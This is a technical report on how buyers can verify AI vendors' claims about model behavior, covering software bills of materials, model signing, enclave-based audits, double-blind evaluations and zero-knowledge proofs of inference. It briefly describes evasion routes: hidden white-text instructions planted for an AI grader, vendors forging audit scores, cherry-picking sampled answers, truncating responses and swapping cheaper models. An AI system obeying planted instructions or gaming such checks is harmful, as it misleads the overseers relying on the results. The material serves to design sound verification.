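An incomplete SBOM can be worse than none. If the vendor's list leaves out Log4j, an agency that searches it will wrongly conclude that it has nothing to fix. CISA's guidance says recipients should be able to draw this kind of conclusion from a component's absence. But the guidance also treats the list's accuracy and completeness as out of scope, as TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* points out. The new signature field proves who wrote the list and the new hash field ties each entry to a particular file, but neither reveals a missing entry.

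Missing entries are a practical concern because the tools that generate SBOMs disagree. In a small 2023 experiment described by TechInformed, researchers ran six tools on 26 open-source Java projects and found that the tools could list different components for the same project. Yu and colleagues, cited in *Beyond Compliance* (2026), compared four tools across 7,876 open-source repositories in nine languages and also found inconsistent lists and omitted components.

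Public code repositories rarely contain SBOMs. *Wild SBOMs* (Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli, 2025) reports a search of more than 94 million repositories that found about 78,000 distinct SBOM files, or roughly one for every 1,200 repositories. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) summarizes an earlier search for repositories that used known SBOM tools, which found 186 that provided an SBOM. These counts understate real use, since many repositories are abandoned or trivial and companies often send SBOMs to customers privately. But they suggest that five years of government encouragement haven't made programmers routinely publish SBOMs.

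### Signing models

Engineers have begun to extend both tools to AI. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a format and a free program for signing models. The program signs a manifest of the model's files and keeps the signature in a separate file, so it works with any model format. Before loading the model, a user's computer checks the signature and compares the files with the manifest. A developer who fine-tunes or compresses the model has to sign the new version.

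The signer can use a long-lived key or Sigstore, a free service that removes the need to keep one. With Sigstore, a developer logs in through an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes. The developer signs the model with a fresh key, records the signature in a transparency log and discards the key. Anyone can later check in the log that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

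CoSAI, which recommends the OpenSSF format, notes that signed claims about integrity and provenance are already common in ordinary software. It added a third class, property claims, such as a benchmark score, because AI models are harder to understand from their files than ordinary software. The OpenSSF format can carry a property claim as an extra field.

Figures on adoption are scarce. NVIDIA has signed every model it has published in its NGC catalog since March 2025, and CoSAI describes NGC as the first major model hub to provide verifiable signatures at scale. The signatures help people who download models, because they can hash the files themselves. The health agency never receives its hosted chatbot's files, so a signature on them is of little use to the agency unless it can learn which files the vendor's server has loaded.

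Bills of materials for AI relate more directly to behavior. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two most widely used SBOM formats, both have fields for models and datasets. Since version 1.5, released in 2023, CycloneDX has let suppliers attach a model card, a structured description of a model's intended uses, limitations and performance. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, added an AI profile with fields for metrics, limitations and a safety risk assessment.

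The vendor could therefore already write "dangerous advice: 0.7%" in a standard AI bill of materials and sign it. But CycloneDX's entry for a performance metric contains only the metric's type, its value, the slice of data and a confidence interval. It has no dedicated field for a digest of the grading program or the number of earlier attempts. A vendor could add these as custom properties, but a buyer's software wouldn't look for them.

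In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials, covering systems, models, datasets and infrastructure. These supplement the general SBOM fields. The guidance is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests it could help companies meet some duties under the EU's AI Act. CISA's general guidance, published two months later, applies to AI software but adds no fields specific to it.

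### Does the comparison hold?

The precedent is most useful for showing which parts of a software requirement would carry over to a model's behavior. To the extent that bills of materials and code signing worked for software, they did so because the product was stable, somebody could check the content, and there was a list of known flaws and a penalty for lying.

Software bills of materials (SBOMs) suit products that change infrequently, because a supplier issues a new one with each version. CISA acknowledges that this is difficult for cloud services, which change so often that the number of SBOMs could overwhelm both suppliers and buyers. The attestation form avoided this problem by covering future versions of a named product until the supplier gave notice. That made sense because the form described a company's working practices, which can stay the same while its product changes. The same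 approach wouldn't work for a failure rate, which applies only to the configuration that the laboratory tested.

An update can also require repeating a whole test, whereas an inventory may need only a few corrections. If the vendor replaces Log4j with a newer version, it has to correct the entries for that library and perhaps a few related ones, but the rest of the SBOM stays accurate. Rewriting one sentence of the system prompt, however, could change any of the 2,000 test answers, so the laboratory has to run the whole test again. Automation makes this practical for occasional updates, but keeping up with daily changes would be much harder, particularly if people review the answers.

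**Checkable content.** A bill of materials is either right or wrong about which components a program contains. A buyer who has the program can scan it with another tool and look for components the supplier left out. How often an AI model gives dangerous advice is harder to check, because the rate depends on who chose the test conversations and what counted as dangerous. Even if everyone agrees on those, chance can change the count in a second test. A buyer can still check a claim about behavior, but has to decide in advance how large a difference would contradict it.

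One rule from SBOM practice would transfer well to behavioral attestations. CISA asks authors who leave a field empty to state whether they don't know the information or are withholding it, and says that buyers may treat an SBOM as incomplete if essential data is withheld. A vendor following the same rule in a behavioral attestation would state whether it never tested its chatbot in Spanish or tested it and is withholding the result, a difference that matters a great deal to a health agency.

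Much of an SBOM's value comes after the sale, when researchers report a new flaw and buyers search their inventories for the affected component. Buyers rely on a shared public catalog of known flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which is under strain. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that the number of entries is surging, and that experts complained CISA's September plan to improve the entries' quality didn't address software identifiers, which SBOM searches depend on.

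No catalog of comparable standing links behavioral faults to model digests. An AI bill of materials could still help. For example, if researchers found that a popular open model gives dangerous advice in long conversations, the agency could look up whether its chatbot derives from that model. A match would justify testing the chatbot but wouldn't show that it is unsafe, because the vendor's later training might have removed the fault or made it worse. Software suppliers already issue advisories stating whether a flaw in a component affects their product, and an AI vendor could do the same after retesting.

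The attestation form warned that a willfully false statement could be a crime under federal law, but its wording would make willful falsehood difficult to prove. A company attested to the best of its officer's knowledge, promised a "good-faith effort" on its supply chain, and said it kept records of its code "to the greatest extent feasible".

Buyers also have civil remedies. In July 2025, the genetics company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it sold sequencing machines to federal agencies while falsely claiming that the machines' software met cybersecurity standards. The case did not depend on one standard form, so repealing that form doesn't remove this kind of liability.

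A behavioral attestation could be easier to enforce than the form was. "The model with digest A gave dangerous advice in 14 of these 2,000 conversations" is a specific statement about the past, and the laboratory's records would show whether it was true. A producer can use a signature to show that somebody else altered the model, but if nobody did, the signature is good evidence that the producer released the model that caused the harm. It is therefore odd that CoSAI argues that signing makes model producers "immune to claims of negligence".

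## How can a test be attested while the model and the questions stay secret?

The health agency can use a digest to check which model it has bought, but not whether that model is any good. Engineers had the same problem with ordinary computers in the early 2000s. A new kind of security chip could sign digests of the software a computer had started, and a film distributor, for example, could demand that signature before sending the computer a file. Sadeghi and Stüble (2004), in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, pointed out that the distributor still had to judge whether that exact combination of software was trustworthy. Every operating system and every patch has its own digest, so they feared that distributors would approve a few popular configurations and shut out everybody else, including Linux users.

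Their alternative was property attestation, in which the computer proves that it has a property the other side cares about without revealing its exact configuration. A property is an aspect of the computer's behavior, judged against a requirement, such as keeping programs strictly separate from one another. Sadeghi and Stüble thought it difficult, if not impossible, for a machine to work out the properties of its own software, so they proposed that a trusted third party evaluate a configuration and certify that it had the property.

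For the chatbot, the testing laboratory is the third party and the property is a low failure rate on a named test. But the laboratory can't run its test unless the weights and the questions are in the same place. If the vendor hands over the weights, it risks losing its most valuable asset. If the laboratory sends its questions to the vendor's servers, the vendor could train the next model on them. Also, as Imamura observes, a certifier's signature doesn't prove that the certifier inspected anything.

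The designs in this section replace the certifier with a public program that runs in a TEE. The program takes in the secrets, runs the test and signs a record of what it did.

### Two secrets in one machine

Schnabl and colleagues call their version Attestable Audits. The vendor and the laboratory must each send a secret to a machine that someone else owns, so the design first gives them a reason to trust it. The TEE boots from a public software image and generates a new key pair. It then signs an attestation containing the new public key and the image's digest. The vendor checks the signature against the hardware maker's key and compares the digest with that of the published image. If both checks succeed, the matching private key exists only inside a TEE running software that anyone can inspect.

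The vendor now encrypts the weights so that only this TEE can decrypt them. The laboratory does the same with its questions and test code. The cloud company that owns the machine handles only encrypted files.

Some TEEs have too little memory for the full model, so the vendor may need to shrink it before the audit. One TEE compresses the model, returns the smaller copy to the vendor encrypted, and signs the digests of both versions together.

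For the audit, a fresh TEE receives the compressed model from the vendor and the test from the laboratory. It runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area within the TEE, so that hostile code hidden in either side's files can't interfere with the measurements. Only one aggregate result comes out. The TEE signs an attestation of the result and publishes it in a transparency log.

The vendor then deploys the chatbot in another TEE, which fetches the earlier attestations from the log and includes them in its own. When the vendor loads a model, the TEE computes its digest and shuts down if the digest doesn't match the attested one. Each user's session starts with empty memory, and each answer comes with its own attestation.

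| Attestation | What it joins | What the agency can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Digests of the full model and the compressed model | The compressed copy came from this model |
| Audit | Digests of the compressed model and of the test code and questions, with the result | This copy got this result on this test |
| Answer | Digest of the model in service, the user's message, the answer and the audit result | The model behind this answer has this audit result |

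A user who received a dangerous answer could take the last of these to a regulator as evidence that the audit had missed something. It would also be sensitive, because the attestation in the published pseudocode contains the user's message and the answer themselves, not digests of them, although the TEE encrypts it before sending it to the user.

In the audit's pseudocode, the signing step lists the digests of the model and the test but omits the result, although the text says the signature covers it. An implementer would need to fix this, because otherwise somebody could attach a different score to a valid signature.

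Even a correct answer attestation covers only the message that reached the TEE, which may not be the message the user typed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* addresses a version of this problem. A grant application may contain hidden instructions to the AI, such as white text on a white page, so the agency has to clean it first. The design records separate digests of the original file and the cleaned text, along with a report of anything suspicious found during cleaning. An auditor can then check whether the agency dropped part of an application before the model scored it. A chatbot vendor that edits or filters messages before they reach the model would need a similar pair of digests.

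If the questions are secret, someone other than the vendor also has to judge whether the test is fair. In Attestable Audits, the auditor and the regulator agree on the questions and the test code beforehand, so the regulator can check for repeated questions or a badly designed grader. The vendor has to accept a score from a test it has never seen. That seems reasonable when everyone knows roughly what the test covers, as with a driving test, but a vendor that fails a secret test of "dangerous advice" will want at least some sample questions and a way to appeal.

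### What the first prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's cloud version of a TEE (also called an enclave). Besides the general-knowledge exam and the toxicity test, they had the compressed Llama-3.1-8B summarize news articles. For comparison, they ran the same compressed model on an ordinary processor with the same number of cores, and the uncompressed model on a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs large models.

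| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct exam answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference summaries (1 = identical) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

A token is a word or part of a word. The scores in the first two columns differ by no more than chance could explain, so they give no evidence that running a test in an enclave changes its result.

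Schnabl and colleagues' enclave prototype costs about 48 times as much as running on a GPU and about 2.2 times as much as running on an ordinary processor. They report the GPU comparison as 21.7 times, but that is the ratio of the ordinary processor's cost ($2.61) to the GPU's ($0.12).

The test would cost 48 times as much in the enclave as on the GPU, but the sum is still small. If the laboratory's 2,000 conversations came to 500 tokens each, the million tokens would cost $58 in the enclave and $1.20 on the GPU. Time is a bigger obstacle. At 1.84 tokens per second, the enclave would take more than six days, compared with less than an hour and a half on the GPU. The laboratory could split the questions among several enclaves, and a week's wait might be tolerable for a yearly test. But these figures are for a model with 8 billion parameters, which had to be compressed to fit, and the models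 that vendors sell to governments are often far larger.

### Moving the test onto a GPU

Most of the added running time came from the lack of a GPU, because signing a record of a computation takes little time. Duddu and colleagues had already shown this with *Laminator*, the precursor of these designs. Asokan, one of Laminator's developers, reports in the talk *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations* that attesting a test score added at most 0.35% to the running time. But Laminator used Intel SGX, a TEE built into the main processor, which was fast enough for small classifiers but too slow for chatbots.

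Newer hardware removes this restriction. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), and NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a confidential mode in which it signs a report on its own configuration. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines the two and includes the GPU's report in the signed evidence, so a vendor's use of an unprotected GPU can be detected from the missing report.

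When this system attests a test result, it signs digests of the model, the test data, the score and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The digest of the virtual machine covers the software that runs the test. The definition of this attestation has no entry for a second AI model that grades the answers. The chatbot's test may well need such a grader, and the laboratory could add an entry for it by writing another measuring script.

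Chantasantitam and colleagues also had to handle data that doesn't fit in protected memory. Training datasets can be hundreds of gigabytes, so training software usually leaves them on disk, outside the TEE, and fetches records as needed. A dishonest host could give the TEE one dataset to compute the digest and different records during training. The remedy is to hash each record when it is used, but training software reads records in random order, and an ordinary running digest would give a different result for each order.

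They solved this with a multiset hash, a kind of digest that doesn't depend on order. Each record *d* gets its position number attached, an ordinary hash function *h* turns the pair into a large number, and the system multiplies all the numbers together:

D = h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q

Here q is a prime number 2,048 bits long, and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by q. The order of multiplication doesn't change a product, so shuffling the data leaves D unchanged. The position numbers make it possible to detect a host that returns record 7 when the TEE requests record 3. The method works only if the software reads every record exactly once. For other cases, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a tree of hashes.

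The laboratory wouldn't need any of this for its 2,000 conversations, which fit easily in memory. It would matter if the vendor wanted to prove that it had trained the chatbot on a particular safety dataset.

The paper reports an overhead of under 11% for common operations, though its tables go up to 11.4%. The tables give overhead as a share of the total running time, and the baseline is a machine that already has its TEE switched on. With the questions in memory, a general-knowledge test of Llama-3.1-8B took 7.9 minutes with attestation and 7.7 without. With the questions on disk, it took 8.8 minutes instead of 7.8. The relative overhead was much larger for a single answer, which took 43 seconds instead of 15, and hashing accounted for nearly all of the difference. A session of 50 questions took 256 seconds instead of 227. A vendor that wanted to attest every answer to the public would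 therefore do better to hash the weights only at startup, as the design in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* does.

Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for ways an attacker could defeat a protocol by intercepting, changing or replaying its messages. Tamarin confirmed, among other things, that a buyer accepts a report only if the expected signing component produced it, and that the output in the report came from the stated operation and inputs. This is good evidence that the design has no logical flaws of the kinds they modeled. The check doesn't cover mistakes in the Python code that implements the design. It also assumes that the hardware is trustworthy and treats the processor and GPU as a single trusted unit.

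### What confidential mode itself costs

Those experiments don't show how much a vendor's system would slow down when the protection is switched on, because their baseline was already running in a TEE. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured this slowdown on a newer generation of chips. They ran each workload on the same machine with and without confidential mode and changed nothing else. With well-configured software, a model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Training on eight GPUs lost 10 to 13%.

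With standard software, confidential mode could slow answers to users by as much as 30 to 40%. Much of the slowdown comes from the processor sending instructions to the GPU over an encrypted channel, where each one takes about 12 microseconds longer. Asad and Grunseid wrote a small program that imitates a language model and needs 181 instructions for each step of text. When the program sent them one at a time, each step took 2.4 times as long as without protection. Recording the sequence in advance and sending it as a unit reduced the slowdown to 4%.

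Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which presumably wants the measured overhead to be low. But they describe the unfavorable configurations in detail, and the paired runs are a sound method. They didn't measure the time needed for attestation or for starting the protected machine, and they didn't test whether the protection works. Their results also cover only a single physical machine, so they don't show the overhead for a model that has to be spread over several.

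Cost is no longer a good reason to refuse an attested test of a model that fits on one such machine. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues listed the lack of support for several confidential GPUs working together as a limit of their approach. A year later, Asad and Grunseid ran a model almost 30 times the size of Llama-3.1-8B on several such GPUs together.

### When the software is secret too

The vendor may not want to publish its server software and filters either. This creates another problem, because a reviewer can usefully examine the source code, but the TEE measures the finished program built from it. A digest of either one doesn't show whether the program was built from the reviewed code.

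Imamura's design, confusingly named Attestable Audit in the singular, closes the gap with two certificates, both issued by public programs running in TEEs. The first program builds the software and signs the digests of the source code, the build settings and the finished program together. This part is earlier work by Hugenroth and colleagues. The second program examines the source code with automated tools and signs the verdict along with the digests of the source code and the build settings.

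The agency's verifier then has a short chain to check:

1. The digest of the program now running on the vendor's server equals the one in the build certificate.
2. The build certificate and the audit certificate contain the same source code digest and the same build settings digest.
3. The TEEs that issued the certificates were running the published building and auditing programs, whose digests the verifier can compute for itself.

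If all three checks pass, the running program was built from source code that received the stated verdict, and the agency has seen neither. The second check fails if a vendor pairs a clean audit of one program with a build of another.

This only works if the building and auditing programs are open to inspection. Otherwise the agency would be trusting somebody's word about the auditor instead of the vendor's word about the chatbot. A public auditing program could still contain a flaw or even a deliberate trap, but outsiders would have a chance to find it.

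Model weights don't need a build step, so the chain is shorter. A TEE with a GPU tests the weights and signs their digest together with the score. In service, an open-source server computes the digest of the weights the vendor loads and includes it in the evidence. The agency can trust that digest because it can read the server's code. Imamura only sketches this case. The working prototype runs a standard security scanner on a Python script inside Intel SGX. This shows that the certificates can be produced, but not that a chatbot's test would run smoothly.

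Imamura's design also protects different secrets than Schnabl and colleagues' version does. It is meant to hide the developer's work from the verifier, and it makes the audit settings public so that everybody can see what the verdict refers to. A laboratory with confidential questions would have to add protection for them.

Digests hide long files much better than short ones. Imamura's claim that the verifier learns nothing else about the secret assumes that the secret is too unpredictable to guess. That assumption is safe for a model's billions of weights. But if the vendor's secret system prompt is a well-known template with two or three words changed, a competitor could hash every likely version until one matched the published digest. The usual fix is to add a long random number to the text before hashing it, and reveal the number only to people entitled to check.

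### Trials between real organizations

In most of these experiments, one research team played every part. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has been testing the separate question of whether a company and a government institute can agree to put their secrets in the same machine.

In 2024, OpenMined ran a trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, using an H100 in a TEE on Microsoft's cloud. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used public stand-ins for the secrets. The old open model GPT-2 replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's questions. Each side treated its stand-in as secret and prepared a fake version in the same format. A researcher could write the test program using the fakes, and both sides then reviewed and approved the program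 before it ran on the originals.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on one call. Moving the files into the TEE, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest of the time writing, reading and approving. Some of them asked for something like a web browser's padlock icon, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates. With a real model, a company's lawyers and security staff would presumably want more time.

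In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced tests of a proprietary Gemini model against confidential questions, run in a trusted execution environment (TEE) on Google's cloud (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The auditing organization AVERI tested it with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the prompts or the model's responses.

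Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models and was about a year old by then, so it was a cautious place to start. Still, a leading AI company had put real weights into a shared TEE and let a government institute test them with questions the company couldn't read. That makes it hard for other companies to argue that such a test is impossible. In the United States, NIST is also working with OpenMined on secure evaluations to inform voluntary standards.

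"Double-blind" describes who could see what during the test. Such an evaluation can keep the model and the questions secret without giving the buyer a signed result or a way to check that the model in service is the one that was tested.

### What every design takes on trust

All these systems require the agency to trust the hardware maker. That means Intel and NVIDIA for Chantasantitam and colleagues' system, and Amazon for Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, where Amazon supplies both the protection and the cloud. Nitro Enclaves also depend on Amazon's hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among many customers. Some other TEEs are designed so that users don't have to trust the hypervisor.

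The agency also relies on the program inside the TEE to work correctly. If the grading code mistakenly counts refusals as failures, the TEE will sign the wrong score, and every check will still succeed.

The designs are meant to withstand different attacks. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, such as tapping the wires between the processor and its memory. They also exclude side channels, in which an attacker infers a secret from indirect signs such as how long a computation takes. Imamura leaves both kinds of attack out of the formal analysis. Schnabl and colleagues include attackers with physical access and rely on memory encryption to stop them, although they cite several published attacks on TEEs that are supposed to offer this protection. None of these researchers claims to stop a machine's owner from switching it off.

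Whoever hosts the audit machine has the best opportunity to attack it physically, and may also have a motive. Imamura points to TEE.fail, an attack that extracts signing keys with less than $1,000 of equipment, and recommends that a neutral third party host the audit. A vendor that hosted its own audit could forge a good score, and a host working for a competitor could steal the model's weights. The Gemini trial ran on Google's cloud, so Google hosted the test of its own model. Nothing suggests that Google interfered, and large cloud companies strictly control who can enter their data centers. But a regulator setting rules for every vendor would probably want the machine kept outside the vendor's own data centers.

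Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several makers' hardware, so that each relying party can choose which attestation to believe. If an agency required matching results from all of them, a forger would have to break every maker's hardware. But repeating the audit also makes secrets harder to protect, because each additional machine holds another copy of the weights and the questions, and an attacker who breaks any one machine gets both. The extra machines would tend to benefit regulators and add risk for the vendor and the laboratory.

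## Can a claim be checked without trusting the hardware?

A zero-knowledge proof lets the health agency check the vendor's arithmetic without trusting Intel, NVIDIA or Amazon to have built a sound TEE. In November 2026, two projects published working proofs for language models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, although only one project's proofs hide the weights. A proof takes roughly 40 to 90 times as much computing as the answer it covers, which is practical for a test but not for every message a public chatbot sends. Other methods need much less computing if the agency only wants to know whether a hosted chatbot still runs the promised model, but the most reliable ones require someone other than the vendor to hold the weights.

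### How a proof of inference works

Inference is the computation that turns a prompt into an answer. In provable inference, a provider commits to a model, then proves that this model produced each response (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026).

The commitment is a short value, much like a digest. The vendor cuts the encoded weights into small pieces, hashes each piece, and then hashes the hashes together until one value remains. It publishes this value before the test. After that, the vendor can't swap in other weights, but it can reveal a single piece and show that the piece belongs to the committed model.

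The vendor then needs a version of the chatbot with exactly one right answer for each prompt. Ordinary models lack this property because they use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. In the common 32-bit format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes to 1. A server may add numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once. The resulting difference can change one word of an answer, which can then change the rest. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore replaces the model with a function that uses only integers and has a fixed rule for every rounding. Each weight becomes a whole number between −127 and 127, with a separate scale factor.

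Most of the computation now consists of very long sums of products. The agency can't redo them without the weights, but it can check them with the sumcheck protocol, a method from the early 1990s. Suppose the vendor claims that g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy adds up to 11 over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1.

1. The vendor sends the formula s(x) = 2 + 7x, which is the sum over y alone. The agency checks that s(0) + s(1) = 2 + 9 = 11.
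2. The agency picks a random x, say 5. Since s(5) = 37, the vendor now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 37.
3. The vendor sends t(y) = 11 + 15y, and the agency checks that t(0) + t(1) = 11 + 26 = 37.
4. The agency picks a random y, say 4. Since t(4) = 71, it checks that g(5, 4) is also 71.

A vendor that claimed a total of 12 would have to send a wrong formula in step 1. The wrong and correct formulas are different straight lines, which cross at most once, so a random x would almost certainly leave the vendor with another false total to defend, and the last check would fail. Sable draws these random numbers from about 2^124 possibilities, so a vendor is very unlikely to get away with cheating by luck.

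Adding four terms directly would be quicker, but the number of rounds grows so slowly that a sum of a million terms needs only 20. After the last round, the agency needs the weights' contribution at a single random point. The vendor supplies that value with evidence that it matches the commitment.

Some steps, such as computing an exponential, aren't sums of products, so the integer model looks up their results in published tables. The vendor proves that every result the model used appears in the right table.

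Fast proof systems work with remainders after division by a prime number (about 2.1 billion in Sable). This makes fraud possible, because a wrong number that differs from the right one by a multiple of the prime has the same remainder, just as 3 o'clock and 15 o'clock look the same on a clock face. Solberg prevents this by proving that every quantity stays small enough to tell the two numbers apart.

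The vendor and the agency don't have to exchange messages live. The vendor can compute each "random" number by hashing everything it has sent so far, which prevents it from picking the numbers it wants. The whole exchange becomes a file that anyone can check later without the weights.

The values the vendor reveals in the procedure so far give away some information about the weights. A zero-knowledge version masks those values with random numbers.

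### From single answers to a test score

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to package such proofs as a test report. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that can be checked without interacting with the prover. The vendor runs the model on every item in a test set and produces one proof per answer, each containing the same hash of the weights. It then bundles the proofs into a "verifiable evaluation attestation". Anyone can confirm that a single model produced all the answers, then calculate the score.

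The models tested were small and included an image classifier for handwritten digits, whose complete attestation was under 100 MB, and a miniature language model run on part of a programming test. Each token from the language model needed a separate proof, although the vendor could compute these in parallel.

If the vendor publishes all the proofs, it also publishes the model's answers, and researchers can search them for problems that the headline score hides. South and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system whose overall accuracy doesn't show that it works better on white and male faces. A competitor could also use the answers to train a copycat model. To prevent this, the vendor can add a proof that reveals only the score, but then somebody has to audit the scoring code. If a second AI model grades the chatbot's answers, that model's work needs proofs as well.

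A zero-knowledge proof protects the vendor's secrets better than the laboratory's. The vendor has the weights, so it normally has to compute the proofs, and it can't do that without seeing the questions. The laboratory should therefore require the commitment before it sends any questions, and avoid reusing them to test the vendor's next model. The TEE audits described earlier can keep both the weights and the questions secret.

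South and colleagues also proposed a way to check that the chatbot in service is the model that was tested. In their "predict, then prove" strategy, the vendor answers users immediately and supplies proofs later. A user or auditor who doubts an answer can challenge the vendor to prove that the model with the published hash produced it.

Challenging the vendor to prove a random sample of conversations takes much less work than proving all of them. If the vendor used a cheaper model for 1% of conversations, 299 random challenges would have a 95% chance of catching it, by the same calculation as for a clean test. This works only if the vendor doesn't know in advance which conversations the auditor will pick and can't edit its records afterward. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a plan from the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, also relies on random samples from records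 that the operator has already committed to.

### What a proof costs in 2026

Researchers long considered proofs of this kind far too slow for language models. The University of Waterloo's *Zero-knowledge Deep Learning* describes zkLLM, a 2024 system that could handle models with up to 13 billion parameters, at 15 minutes per proof. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) gives much longer times, about 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer and 18 days to check it.

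That estimate was probably a misreading. The two figures match zkLLM's times of 986 and 803 seconds multiplied by 2,000. According to Solberg, the 986 seconds went to committing to the model, which zkLLM does only once, and the 803 seconds to proving 2,048 tokens together. A single pass can cover a whole answer because the vendor knows all the answer's tokens before the proof starts.

Newer systems are much faster. *NANOZK* proves each of the model's layers separately. Sable proves all 64 layers of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, for a sequence of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Per parameter and token, this is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, though some of the gain comes from a newer GPU.

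At a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, Solberg's proof costs 6.4 cents. The 4,096 tokens include both the prompt and the answer, so a test with 10,000 prompts of that total length would cost:

10,000 × 92.5 seconds ≈ 257 GPU-hours

257 GPU-hours × $2.50 ≈ $640

One GPU would need nearly 11 days, but 20 GPUs could finish in about 13 hours. Proving four sequences together would cut the cost to about $440. The agency would receive about 1.4 terabytes of proofs, which would take about 52 hours to check on one processor core. The 299 random challenges would cost only $19.

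Solberg reports that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as inference, but the baseline is the project's own software for running the integer model. Compared with standard software running an 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-32B, the factor is about 90. The workload was a long prompt with a 16-token answer. For the same total length, a longer answer takes more time to generate but hardly any more to prove, so the ratio could be lower for a chatbot that answers one user at a time.

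### Sable and FlashProve

The other system, FlashProve, comes from Anthropic and collaborators at universities and companies. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token. FlashProve hides the weights, and the code is free to use.

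Solberg's detailed comparison shows that the two systems prove different things. Solberg is describing a competitor, but also lists Sable's disadvantages.

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |
| Longest text per proof | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Part of the answer it checks | Every token | One token by default; optionally all, by a looser standard |
| Random choice of words | Checked | Not checked |
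| Answer cut short | Rejected | Accepted as a shorter answer |
| Proof size | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens |
| Time to check on one processor core or thread | 19 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Computing compared with standard 8-bit serving | About 90 times | 72 times across runs, 94 at the heaviest load |

FlashProve's default setting suits a multiple-choice exam, where each answer is a single letter. It proves a batch of 24 prompts, each 1,024 tokens long, in 223 seconds, so 10,000 exam questions of that length would take about 26 hours on one H100. A conversation with a person in distress needs the optional setting, which checks every token against a looser standard than whether it was the model's most likely choice.

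Cut-off answers also matter for the chatbot. Suppose its answers to people in crisis end with a telephone number for immediate help. A server could cut off the number and still produce a valid FlashProve proof for the rest of the answer. Sable also proves that the answer ended where the model's rules required.

Sable's check on random word choice would also stop a vendor from picking the safest of several answers. Chatbots usually pick each word partly at random, so a vendor could ask the same question ten times and submit the answer it likes best. In Sable, the laboratory supplies a random number that fixes all these choices, so the vendor has only one valid answer to submit. The vendor can still refuse to answer an awkward question, so the laboratory should count refusals as failures unless it can confirm a technical reason.

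Sable is unsuitable for a company with a secret model because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals a small random sample of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them all. Two tests of 10,000 prompts each would exceed that number. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights, but each one works for only about 16 million requests. Making a new one takes 39 minutes, which is a small inconvenience for a test.

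A hidden system prompt is also a problem, because Sable's verifier needs every token the model received, including any instructions the vendor added. A vendor that wanted to keep those instructions secret would need a system that could hide part of the input as well as the weights.

The agency must also get the commitment from somewhere other than the server it is checking. If the model is public, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published files. If the model is secret, the laboratory should list both the commitment and the ordinary digest in its report. Someone must also verify that both refer to the same weights, because a proof tied to the commitment doesn't show which files the laboratory tested.

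Finally, the agency has to rely on the software that checks the proofs. Anthropic's team proved the security of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. They wrote a slow verifier in Lean and a fast one in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. The program that makes the proofs isn't formally verified. A bug in that program shouldn't make a correct verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the model's weights.

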